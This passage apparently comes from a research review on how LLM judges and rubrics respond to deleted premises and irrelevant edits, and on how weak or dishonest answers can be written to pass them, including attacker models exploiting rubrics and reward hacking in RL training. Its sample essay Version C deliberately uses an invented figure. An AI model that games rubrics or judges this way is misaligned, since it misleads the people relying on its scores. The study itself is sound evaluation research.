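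The score from the judge that favours length falls by 9 points when the reason is deleted and by 8 when the idle sentence is deleted, so only 1 point of the drop is due to losing the reason. Without the idle sentence as a control, this judge would seem to respond to support. The judge that counts reasons passes the deletion test but fails the swap. A lenient judge using the five-item organ donation rubric would do the same, because Version A would lose the point awarded for giving two relevant reasons after the deletion but keep it after the swap. The swap is therefore more useful for detecting rubric gaming.

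### How far should the score fall?

A small fall is sometimes correct, because the remaining premises may still support the conclusion. Premises are independent if each supports the conclusion without the other, and linked if they support it only together. "An opt-out rule would save patients' lives" and "It would spare grieving families from guessing what the dead person wanted" are independent. These two are linked: "The state may take a dead person's organs if that person had a fair chance to refuse and didn't" and "An opt-out rule gives everyone a fair chance to refuse." Neither gives the rule much support without the other.

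Suppose an essay gives two independent reasons for its conclusion, 60% of careful readers would find each reason enough on its own, and a reader's verdict on one doesn't depend on their verdict on the other. Then 84% will find at least one of them enough. Deleting one lowers that share to 60%, a fall of 24 points. With three such reasons, deleting one lowers the share from 94% to 84%, a fall of 10 points. If 84% accept the conclusion because of two linked premises, deleting either should take the share close to zero.

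Deleting one of an argument's three independent reasons would lower its score only slightly, whether the judge is good or ignores support altogether. The researcher can distinguish these judges by also deleting the other two reasons, which should make a good judge's score fall sharply. Deleting a bad reason should not lower a good judge's score and may even raise it.

Researchers can compare linked and independent premises without saying exactly how many points a premise is worth, but they have to agree on which premises are linked, and people can disagree about that in a moral argument. To check the size of a fall in the score, experts would have to rate the control and ablated versions too.

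When a judge rates nearly every argument highly, its scores differ little. *ARGORA* (2026), which describes a system in which several models debate a question, reports that models often gave arguments between 0.8 and 1.0 regardless of quality. A fall of 0.02 on such a scale could reflect a large loss of support or nothing at all, so the judge has to score each version more than once.

### Judges that put the premise back

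A judge may fill in a deleted premise from its own knowledge or from the rest of the essay. In Version A, the sentence after the deleted reason still mentions "willing donors who never registered". A reader can recover the reason from that phrase, so a judge that barely lowered the score might be right. To remove the reason fully, the researcher would have to edit the phrase as well.

In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) deleted a required step from worked solutions to school maths problems and asked four small open models whether the answer followed. The models passed between 78% and 99% of these solutions. Madiraju notes that passing them can be defensible, since a reader can often infer a missing step and the question was only whether the answer followed. One model also passed almost everything it was given. The largest model was more discriminating, rejecting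 2.0% of intact solutions, 4.7% of those with a missing step and 29.3% of those with an invented fact.

That judge detected foreign material far more often than a gap, but the same models did the opposite when they answered questions themselves. One problem gave no prices, and when the question added that Jones was born in Ohio, a model replied that the total in dollars could not be determined. When the question instead added that Jones sold each item for $3, the same model calculated a total without comment. Madiraju acknowledges that accepting the price may just be a cooperative way to read the question. Still, an invented premise that lets the reasoning continue may be detected less often than a gap in some tasks and more often in others, so a test of judges needs both deletions and swaps.

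Gap-filling is easiest to identify in formal logic, where a program can check each step. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a derivation that moves from "operational" and "dispensers" to "controlled" without citing the rule that connects them. The formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it. Judges do better when the error is in a stated step. *C2-Faith* (2026) replaced one step of a correct chain of mathematical reasoning with a plausible but illogical one, and all three judges caught 79.8% of the replacements.

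The wording of the question probably matters too. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) asked models whether a set of formal premises was enough to prove a conclusion. Their F1 score was about 0.93, where 1 is perfect, whether the incomplete sets lacked one premise or four. So a judge that overlooks a gap while grading may find it when asked directly whether the premises suffice.

In ethics, the missing premise is often a principle. A writer defending an opt-out rule for organ donation may argue that everyone will have a fair chance to refuse, without stating that a fair chance to refuse makes it permissible to take organs. A judge can't fail every argument that leaves a principle unstated, but many opponents of the rule deny this one. A judge that fills it in settles the disputed question in the writer's favour, and the score will hardly fall when a researcher deletes the principle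 from a version that states it.

Negating the principle prevents the judge from filling it in. If an essay says that a fair chance to refuse is not enough, that premise counts against the essay's conclusion. But negation can also make an essay inconsistent. If Version A said that nearly everyone who would donate registers, that claim would fit poorly with the next sentence, and a judge might react to the inconsistency. The judge might also penalize the new claim for being false, so the researcher should check whether the score fell on sufficiency or only on acceptability.

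### Edits that should change nothing

A judge could show high sensitivity just because its scores change after any edit. To check for this, an evaluator can paraphrase the essay or add an irrelevant detail and see whether the score stays the same. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines the two tests, using some edits that make a response violate its rubric and others that change its wording, layout or length but not its quality.

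A judge can ignore changes that shouldn't affect the score without responding to those that should. For example, a judge that gave every essay 7 out of 10 would never be affected by a paraphrase. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that judges scored 0.945 for ignoring changes that shouldn't matter, but only 0.319 for responding to those that should. All seven judges were also better at detecting when a claim had become broader than when it had become firmer. In the organ donation debate, replacing "some countries" with "every country" would make a claim broader, while replacing "probably" with "certainly" would make it firmer. The judges' relative weakness at detecting firmer claims is worrying if they are used to assess support, because a firmer conclusion needs stronger reasons.

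Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on a large scale in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. They made 2,400 edits to answers that GPT-4 Turbo had written to general prompts. Most edits damaged the answer, for example by removing a critical fact or negating one, but 516 should have left the score unchanged. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, changed its score when it graded one answer at a time and explained its grade.

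| What the edit affected | Score changed, plain prompt | Score changed, rubric prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of long-form writing | 43% | 15% |
| Facts | 46% | 27% |
| Following instructions | 43% | 20% |
| Reasoning | 75% | 67% |
| Nothing that matters | 29% | 4% |

Doddapaneni and colleagues concluded that the simpler prompts worked better for grading single answers, but the results for harmless edits make that less clear. With the plain prompt, the judge changed its score after 29% of these edits, so much of its apparent sensitivity to errors may have been instability. Subtracting the harmless-edit percentages in the last row from the other rows leaves the rubric prompt ahead on facts (23 points against 17), instructions (16 against 14) and reasoning (63 against 46), and behind only on long-form writing (11 against 14). The subtraction is rough, because the percentages don't distinguish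 rises from falls. The rubric prompt also allowed only scores from 1 to 3, which can hide small drops in quality, and a five-point scale helped slightly.

Newer judges are steadier, but they still often fail to respond correctly when a text gets worse. In two of the tests in *MAWILE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna changed its verdict after about 6% of edits that preserved the meaning, compared with 2% to 3% of the time when the question was repeated without any edit. After edits that deliberately made a text worse, the model's verdict moved in the right direction only 63% of the time in one test and 65% in the other.

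In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested how irrelevant detail affects models' own verdicts on moral questions, not their scores for arguments. They collected 60 distractors, half short stories and half images, about things like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, because those could excuse someone from an ordinary duty. They then placed the stories before moral scenarios and compared the models' verdicts with and without them.

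Even in scenarios with a clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B less likely to choose the action that followed the moral rule. The average fall was more than 30 percentage points compared with no story. Neutral stories are a better baseline, and compared with them the largest fall for any model was somewhat more than 10 points. Much of the 30-point shift therefore seems to come from adding text of any kind. GPT-4.1 was less affected, and many of its shifts were not statistically significant.

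Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made the effect larger in two of them. A developer who finds that irrelevant detail changes a judge's essay scores may therefore not be able to fix the problem by adding an instruction. When the test is used on essays, only the scores for support should stay the same, because a story about a picnic would make an argument for opt-out donation less clear.

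### Planted errors in arguments

Before language models were used as judges, researchers trained classifiers to recognize weak support. Stab and Gurevych (2017), in *Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays*, had people label arguments from student essays as sufficiently supported or not, and their best classifier was right 84% of the time. But a classifier can do well on ordinary essays by using features that usually accompany good support. To test whether it depends on the support itself, researchers have to change only the support.

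In *ConQRet*, Dhole, Shu and Agichtein (2025) planted errors in expert-written arguments from the debate website ProCon.org. They had GPT-4o rewrite 5 or 20 sentences in an argument to contradict both the original argument and its source documents. The arguments averaged 32 sentences, so this changed about 16% or 63% of an average-length argument. Judges then scored how well each argument matched its sources.

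The damaged arguments scored lower under all seven grading prompts, but the size of the drop varied widely. Under a prompt for one direct score, the average fell from 0.86 to 0.55 after five changes and to 0.19 after twenty. Under a much longer prompt, which also required ratings of every source document and of the fifteen dimensions of argument quality, the average fell only from 0.98 to 0.94 and then to 0.73. Dhole and colleagues compared three of the prompts with human ratings of argument quality, and the long prompt's scores agreed best with those ratings. The human ratings covered only 25 arguments, but the result suggests that a judge's scores can match people's comparatively well and still barely fall when one sentence in six contradicts its source.

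Dhole and colleagues also tried smaller steps, with 2 or 10 altered sentences, and found that judges could not reliably tell neighbouring levels apart. The models were from 2024. The design also has no control in which the same number of sentences were changed harmlessly. In their published example, the rewritten sentence mentions six deaths from an online challenge and then denies that there were any fatalities, so a judge could have reacted to this inconsistency without consulting the sources. Also, an argument whose premises contradict their sources has mainly lost acceptability, not support.

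In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) came closer to premise ablation with proper controls. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro edit 300 research reports written by language models. Some edits introduced a single defect, such as a missing warrant (the statement that connects evidence to a conclusion). Others changed only the surface, for instance by repeating points at greater length or labelling existing statements as "evidence". Two trained annotators checked that each edit made only the intended change. Judges then compared each edited report with the original.

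GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max were much better than DeepSeek-V3 at penalizing the planted defects. OpenAI's o3 had particular trouble with missing warrants and broken links between neighbouring sentences. Zhao and colleagues suggest that judges built for reasoning tend to repair such gaps themselves. That would fit the other evidence on gap-filling, but it can't be the full explanation, because GPT-5 is also a reasoning model and did well. Among the surface edits, adding length most consistently made judges prefer the edited report.

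Zhao and colleagues also checked whether a defect lowered only the matching score. With Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, one defect often lowered scores for unrelated qualities too, which looks like the halo effect described earlier. Premise ablation on essays should include the same check. If deleting a reason lowers the clarity score as much as the sufficiency score, the judge may be responding to a general drop in quality without assessing the essay's support.

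These comparisons placed the two versions side by side, but a judge in training usually scores one essay at a time. The reports were also mostly about practical and factual questions. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have removed or negated premises in moral arguments and measured how a judge's scores respond. A judge's record of catching gaps in maths steps or market reports is weak evidence about moral arguments, because those gaps rarely consist of a principle that half the readers reject.

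### When the essays come from a trained model

A judge could pass all of these tests on ordinary essays and still fail on optimized ones. A researcher tries a limited set of edits, while optimization favours whatever the judge overrates, including things nobody thought to test. If a judge catches 95% of essays with missing support, and its mistakes are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one goes undetected when a model writes sixteen such essays, and a 96% chance when it writes 64. Best-of-n selection would keep an undetected essay, and reinforcement learning would make the model write more like it. The weak judge's problems in the medical training runs were likewise hard to see from ordinary responses.

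Researchers can repeat the ablation on essays from late in training, but they have to read the results differently. Deleting "organ donation saves lives" from Version B should barely lower the score, because the sentence gave no reason to prefer opt-out to opt-in. If the score falls by 18 points, the judge had been giving those points for a sentence that didn't support the argument. The same drop on Version A would count in the judge's favour, so only someone who has assessed the support in both essays can tell whether a drop reflects well or badly on the judge.

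## How easily can a weak text be written to pass a rubric?

People were trying to fool essay-scoring programs long before language models became judges. ETS, which runs the GRE (an admissions test for graduate study), has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing experts who knew how e-rater worked to write essays that would score higher or lower than they deserved. Two trained readers also scored the essays. The experts were better at getting scores that were too high than too low, and Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater could be inaccurate if a high-stakes test relied on it alone. Powers and colleagues (2014) report in a chapter with the same title that later versions flag essays of this kind.

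### Nonsense that scored well

Companies selling such programs replied that an expert might fool the programs but an ordinary student could not. Les Perelman, who had taught writing at MIT, tested this claim with another computer, which he called "less intelligent than any student" in a remark quoted in *ChatGPT vs. BABEL* on the education blog Curmudgucation. His BABEL generator (Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator) produces fluent nonsense on a given topic.

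Perelman's *BABEL Generator* lists e-rater's scores for 38 of these essays, 19 for each of the GRE's two writing tasks. The first five scored 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6 out of 6. The essay that scored 4 had 489 words, while the other four had between 896 and 975. Another essay got 0, with a notice that it was too long to score accurately.

The scores were possible because e-rater measured features that usually accompany good writing. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a small set of these features, including average word length, which stood in for a rich vocabulary. Perelman explains in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that BABEL was meant to show that students could add such features to any paper, however incoherent, and score well.

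ETS researchers responded with a detector, described in the patent *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2023). It is a classifier trained on both nonsensical computer-generated essays and good-faith ones. Perelman objected that the detector is unnecessary because no student could run BABEL during a test. A student could still learn to add long words to a weak essay, and a detector trained on BABEL's nonsense might miss this.

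Students can also memorize sentences that fit any topic, such as "This argument rests on several assumptions that deserve careful examination." This shell language, as researchers call it, makes an essay longer and gives it the structure of an argument without adding content, much like "Together these reasons are sufficient" in Version B. Derrick Higgins and Michael Heilman proposed in 2014 that developers measure how susceptible a scoring program is to such tricks before putting it into use.

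A language model would probably reject most of BABEL's essays, because it can usually tell whether sentences make sense together. But language models have also made it easier to write for a scorer, because they can read a rubric and write a coherent text that meets each criterion, while BABEL could only produce nonsense with the right features. A reader may need to know the subject to see what is wrong with such a text.

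### When the honest answer is that the evidence doesn't say

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested how well language models write rubrics for questions that push towards an unsupported answer. Each of its 169 tasks has a question and an evidence packet, a few documents that are the only permitted source. The packet may, for example, be too thin to answer the question or contain sources that contradict each other, and an honest answer has to say so. Each task also has a certificate, hidden from the model writing the rubric, that lists what an honest answer must do and which claims the evidence doesn't allow.

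One task was to give a single percentage, without hedging, for the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The packet reports no prevention trials, so it doesn't support any percentage. Claude Sonnet nevertheless wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials had been done. An answer asserting 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

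Each test has four steps:

1. A model reads the question and the packet and writes a rubric.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer to score as high as possible, whether or not it is honest.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores this answer and a fixed honest one against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5, now acting as verifier, checks the attacker's answer against the certificate.

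The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one. The exploitation rate is the share of tasks on which this happens. (This differs from the exploitation rate that Mahmoud and colleagues measured during training.)

Qin and colleagues tested eleven models as rubric writers on 150 of the tasks, and again on a stress set of 45 hard ones. The table shows six of these models and two fixed kinds of rubric.

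| Source of the rubric | Exploited, 150 tasks | Exploited, 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| One generic rubric favouring decisive, well-cited answers | – | 64% |
| Rubrics written from the certificates | – | 0% |

Seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that the attacker exploited at least as often as the generic rubric, even though the generic rubric penalizes hedging and might seem designed to fail. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can guide the attacker. It can learn which unsupported claim to make from a criterion such as "reports the score", while a generic rubric gives it no such target. The four strongest models wrote rubrics that the attacker exploited less often than the generic one, so specific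 criteria don't necessarily have this effect.

In the 2,100 tests with full records, the attacker's answer violated the certificate 522 times, and the judge scored it below the honest answer in only eight of those cases. The comparison favored the attacker, though, because the attacker wrote for the rubric and the honest answer was fixed in advance. An honest answer written for the same rubric might have scored higher, but in the ivermectin task it couldn't have earned full marks, because one criterion required the unsupported figure.

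The rates on the stress set are high partly because Qin and colleagues included a task only if the attacker had already exploited the rubrics of at least two of three reference models. When three of the models wrote new rubrics for the same tasks, their rates fell by 8 to 16 percentage points. The rates on the 150 tasks are therefore a better guide to how common the problem is.

The rates also depend heavily on the verifier, the model that checks the attacks against the certificates. Qin and colleagues kept the same 45 rubrics written by Opus 5, the same attacks and the same judge's scores, and changed only the verifier. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with Opus 5 as verifier, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two verifiers both flagged all fifteen attacks that Opus 5 had flagged, but no person reviewed the attacks on which the verifiers disagreed, so the true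 rate is unknown.

The result of 0 out of 45 for certificate-based rubrics needs similar caution. Those rubrics give no marks to an answer that makes a prohibited claim, and the verifier checks for the same claims. The result shows that the judge can apply a good rubric to these tasks and that this attacker failed to get around it, but it can't show that the certificates are correct.

A certificate could cover part of a moral argument. In the earlier example, donations rose in three countries that had also hired transplant staff, so a certificate could prohibit the claim that the opt-out rule caused the rise. But no packet of evidence can settle whether silence counts as consent, so anyone who wrote a certificate on that question would be taking a side.

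### Rubrics written from several viewpoints

A rubric may be easy to satisfy because its writer considered the task from only one point of view. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, write two rubrics for each of 400 prompts. It wrote one as a general evaluator. For the other, it wrote separate criteria as a user, a subject expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist, and the researchers combined them.

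GPT-4o then wrote an answer for each rubric, with instructions to meet every criterion but otherwise make the answer as poor as possible. Finally, GPT-4o rated the overall quality of both answers from 0 to 10 without seeing the rubrics. A high rating is a good sign for the rubric, because even an answer written to be bad had to be fairly good to pass.

Fu and colleagues conclude that rubrics written from one viewpoint leave whole aspects of quality unchecked. Their main example is a request to analyse the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The single-viewpoint rubric rewards listing all the companies. The combined rubric rewards saying that this is impractical and proposing a narrower scope, a kind of honesty that ImpossibleRubrics also tests. But the sample answer presented as passing the single-viewpoint rubric covers only Apple and Amazon, so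 a strict judge would have failed it on that rubric's first criterion. The same model also wrote and rated the answers, with no separate check that they met their rubrics.

The rubrics that combine viewpoints may also be harder to satisfy just because they are longer. Fu and colleagues controlled for length in a separate test of how often rubrics identified the better response. They generated the single-viewpoint rubric five times and pooled the criteria. The pooled rubrics were right 43.9% and 45.1% of the time on two benchmarks, compared with 51.2% and 55.1% for the multi-viewpoint rubrics. Different viewpoints seem to improve accuracy by more than added length does, but the experiment with deliberately poor answers did not control for length.

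Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their five viewpoints are fixed, although a coding task and a moral question call for different ones. On organ donation, a transplant surgeon, a bereaved relative and someone with a religious objection would probably contribute more than a linguist. A rubric that included the objector's criteria would be much harder to satisfy with an essay that ignored consent.

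### The weakest answer that meets every criterion

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) make the search for bad answers a routine part of writing a rubric. They give a model the task and the current rubric and ask for the weakest plausible response that still meets every criterion. The model identifies the minimum each criterion requires, then makes everything else as vague, shallow or incomplete as it can. It is not allowed to write nonsense or blatantly contradict itself. A separate reviewer then sees the task and the response, but not the rubric, and lists specific defects.

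Tkachenko and colleagues use these defects to repair the rubric. In their first round of revisions, this step raised the average rank correlation between the rubric's scores and those of experts' rubrics from 0.362 to 0.388, more than any other step. The tasks covered finance, law, consulting, physics, consumer questions and health. The improvement suggests that the weak answers exposed at least some faults that experts also care about.

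The same search works on the five-item organ donation checklist. This time the judge is strict and accepts a reason only if it favours opt-out over opt-in.

| Criterion | The least that meets it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| States a conclusion | One sentence | The conclusion may be too strong for the reasons. |
| Gives two relevant reasons | Two claims that favour opt-out | They may be false or trivial. |
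| Says why the reasons suffice | One clause beginning with "because" | It may ignore everything on the other side. |
| Raises an objection | Any objection that somebody holds | It may be the easiest one to answer. |
| Replies to the objection | One reason against it | A harder objection may go unanswered. |

The result might be Version C:

> Organ donation should be opt-out. Under an opt-in rule, nine in ten willing donors never register, so their organs go unused. An opt-out register also costs less to keep because few people would refuse, which makes it shorter. These reasons are enough because the rule would save lives and money. Some believers fear that the rule would force them to donate, but they can register a refusal.

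Version C earns all five points, one more than Version A. Its reasons would make no sense if the writer swapped "opt-out" and "opt-in", and its objection is the one that earlier passed all four tests for token counterarguments. But the figure of nine in ten is made up, the cost of keeping a register hardly matters beside the other considerations, and the essay never discusses whether silence is consent.

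Version B scored well only because the judge was lenient, so a stricter judge would mark it lower. Version C would still pass, because the checklist has no criterion for whether premises are believable, how much the reasons matter or which objection deserves an answer. A reviewer who hadn't seen the checklist would probably notice that a source is missing and that the text doesn't address consent. A reviewer already sure that silence can count as consent might overlook the second omission.

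Rubricon also removes criteria that an evasive answer could meet. Its instructions flag criteria that test whether an answer declares a method rather than whether it carries the method out. The criterion "Says why the reasons suffice" has a similar weakness if the judge accepts a bare assertion. The instructions also flag criteria that reward saying "I don't know" over making reasonable assumptions. Removing those could backfire on the ImpossibleRubrics tasks, where the honest answer is often to admit a gap in the evidence. In an argument rubric, it would remove credit for honest hedges as well as empty ones.

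### From a possible text to a likely one

A deliberately weak text that passes a rubric proves that the rubric has a gap, but a model may never find that gap during training. The attackers in these tests could read the rubric and were told to exploit it, while a model in training usually has neither advantage.

How often the model writes the weak text by chance therefore matters a lot. One pass through 12,500 prompts with sixteen drafts each produces 200,000 drafts. If one draft in a thousand exploits the gap, the model will write about 200 of them, and training can reinforce them. If only one in a million does, there is an 82% chance that the model writes none, which may explain the two planted biases that models never adopted. The faults in Version C are probably not rare, since models often invent figures and choose easy objections. A developer can check by counting how often the same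 faults appear in ordinary drafts.

Qin and colleagues ran a small test of choosing answers by rubric score when no one was trying to game the rubric. For each of 18 hard tasks, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers without seeing the rubric, and the judge scored them against a rubric written by Claude Opus. In five tasks, none of the answers was honest, so no selection method could have helped. In the other thirteen, the highest-scoring answer was honest. Choosing by score gave a dishonest answer in 27.8% of tasks, compared with 44.4% for choosing at random. A rubric that an attacker can exploit may therefore still help in choosing among ordinary drafts.

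Thirteen tasks are too few to rule out a problem. If selecting by the rubric gave a dishonest answer in a fifth of such cases, all thirteen would still be honest about 5% of the time. Choosing among five drafts is also very light optimization pressure, and no model was trained on the scores.

Likewise, a failed attack is only limited evidence that a rubric is safe, because an attacker that writes one answer per rubric may miss a weakness that appears somewhere in 200,000 drafts.

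Sometimes the writer can read the rubric, as when a student studies the published marking criteria or a user pastes them into a prompt. Training can also use texts written by a model that has seen the rubric. In the earlier science experiment, a small model imitated answers that a larger one had written to fit the rubrics. A small model can learn this way from a weak text that it would never have found by chance.

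## Which withstands optimization better, a checklist or an overall judgement?

A developer who worries that texts like Version C will pass a checklist could instead ask the judge for one overall score. This choice depends on accuracy, meaning how well a score sorts texts that nobody wrote to please the judge, and robustness, meaning whether the score still works after a model has trained on it. Researchers have measured accuracy far more often because it doesn't require a training run.

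### Accuracy on fixed texts

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. The atomic judge split the candidate into single claims and checked each one, while the holistic judge applied a short rubric to the whole answer. The table shows the range of accuracy across four judge models.

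| Dataset | What was wrong with the flawed answers | Atomic | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Half of the content was missing | 55.0–77.8% | 69.8–85.0% |
| QAMPARI | Half of the list was missing | 92.8–97.5% | 99.3–99.8% |
| TruthfulQA | They stated a misconception | 96.3–97.8% | 93.0–97.0% |

Checking claims one by one works well for finding false claims, but it doesn't show the judge what the answer left out. With this atomic design, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers as incomplete. When judges instead split the reference into parts and looked for each one in the answer, accuracy on ASQA rose to between 86.8% and 97.5%, well above the holistic design.

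Zhang built the labels mechanically, by cutting answers in half. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand, to a looser standard, the atomic design did slightly better. The holistic prompt also mentioned completeness, which the main atomic prompt did not, but an atomic prompt that mentioned it still did worse than the holistic one on ASQA with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge.

A moral essay has no reference answer to split into claims. A judge that went through Version C claim by claim could examine both reasons and the reply to the believers without detecting that the essay doesn't address consent. A rubric item that names the consent objection would expose the omission, as a reference answer would.

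An overall verdict can miss omissions too if the judge isn't told to look for them. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three Claude models grade security reports, some of which had missed a planted problem. When asked only for a verdict, the judges passed every correct report, but also 75% to 100% of the flawed ones. With six hand-written checks per report, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught every flaw and still passed 96% of the correct reports.

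Other tests compare checklist scores with people's judgements. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) tested two kinds of automatically written checklist. One gave the response that people preferred a higher score in 75 of 100 pairs and a lower score in 10; for the other, the figures were 70 and 16. The paper's closest case to argument was authors' replies to peer reviewers, where checklist scores correlated with the reviewer's rating at only 0.19 to 0.27. The low correlation is not surprising, because a good reply cannot make up for a weak paper. Zhou and Tan did not have the same judge give plain overall scores, so their results show that checklist scores are informative about quality, but not that they are more informative than overall scores.

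He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, using 620 pairs of responses in which the better one was known, mostly in subjects like mathematics, programming and law. A small judge, gpt-oss-20b, picked the better response 69.8% of the time with direct scores, 75.4% when it scored separate criteria and weighed them against each other, and 77.6% when the two scores were combined. The strongest judge, Qwen3.5-35B, reached 87.4% with direct scores, and no criterion-based or combined method improved on that. Breaking a judgement into criteria seems to help weak judges most, and strong ones may already weigh the criteria without instructions to do so.

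### What training can exploit in each

One advantage of using a checklist in training is that, when the score rises, a developer can see which criteria models now meet more often and read a sample of those verdicts. Overall scores can also be biased towards length, confidence and polish, but none of these should help a response meet an item like "answers the objection that silence is not consent".

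A survey by Han, Yan and colleagues, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) as evidence that separately checkable requirements consistently beat reward models that give a single score. The 2025 paper uses a different checklist for each instruction. Its researchers wanted every requirement to be objective and to cover only one aspect, because undeserved credit tends to harm reinforcement learning more than withheld credit does. Even so, models in their early experiments sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. In ethics, the equivalent would be a model writing that it will weigh consent against lives saved and answer the main objection, without doing either.

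An overall judgement can penalize faults that nobody thought to list, but training can exploit the judge's general preferences. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded moral arguments for winning overall comparisons, the arguments became more commanding and contained fewer concessions.

Developers can also combine the two. Gunjal and colleagues call the usual weighted sum explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list of criteria, with labels for their importance, and gives the response one score from 1 to 10. They found implicit aggregation the stronger of the two overall and described fixed weighted sums as sometimes brittle. They also trained models on overall scores given without a list, and tested everything on HealthBench:

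| What the judge used to give its 1–10 score in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No list | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A list written by a model that saw the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A list written by physicians | 34.8% |

These lists were specific to each prompt, and a fixed list of generic criteria did worse. This suggests that a rubric may also do worse if it scores every essay on whether it has relevant reasons and an objection. However, the fixed list used a plain sum, so the scoring rule may explain part of the difference.

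The benchmark also favours training with lists, because HealthBench scores are checklist scores. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, and it is the same weak judge that gave so much undeserved credit in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. The table shows that training with a list helps a model meet lists of criteria. Finding out whether the answers got better required testing them against a standard that training had not used.

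### Changing only the scoring rule

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) did this for medical advice, giving each model two scores. Coverage is the HealthBench score on case-specific criteria, the kind that training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both. On a set of physicians' verdicts, it scored 0.62 for agreement, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

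The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the usual weighted sum three times. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat that saved the model every 50 steps, well over half of the fall in appropriateness came in the first 50 steps. When one user in the test wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

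They then kept the criteria word for word and changed how the verdicts combine. In conjunctive grouping, a group of criteria earns its weight only if all of them hold:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here q_i is 1 if the response complies with criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and W_k is the total weight of group k. The researchers' own method, ProRubric, goes further by having a language model sort each checklist into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. Each description ends with a failure clause, a condition under which the group earns nothing whatever else the answer contains. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups. The first covers recognising an emergency and earns nothing if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

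| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |

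Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and having the judge read the list and give one score recovered nearly 40%, as much as ProRubric did. With a model twice the size, the single score did slightly better than ProRubric, at 47.6 against 45.8. Giving partial credit within ProRubric's groups made almost no difference, so strict conjunction is not essential. None of the rewards that did better gives points for a criterion on its own.

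In the earlier example, raising the chance of mentioning an objection from 0.40 to 0.95 added eleven times as much reward as raising the chance of enough support from 0.05 to 0.10. Suppose the two criteria instead form one group, worth 0.4 of the total weight, which is rewarded only when both are met. If they are met independently, the gains become 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.011 and 0.4 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.008, so the first change adds only about 1.4 times as much as the second. However, only 2% of drafts meet both criteria at first, so 72% of sets of sixteen drafts would contain none that does, and those sets would provide no training signal for the two criteria. The researchers had this problem when they merged every criterion into a single group. About two thirds of the sets of responses then received identical rewards, and coverage was lower than with several groups.

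They also ran the earlier editing test on the other rewards (changes are on a scale of 100):

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups | One overall score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Reword the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

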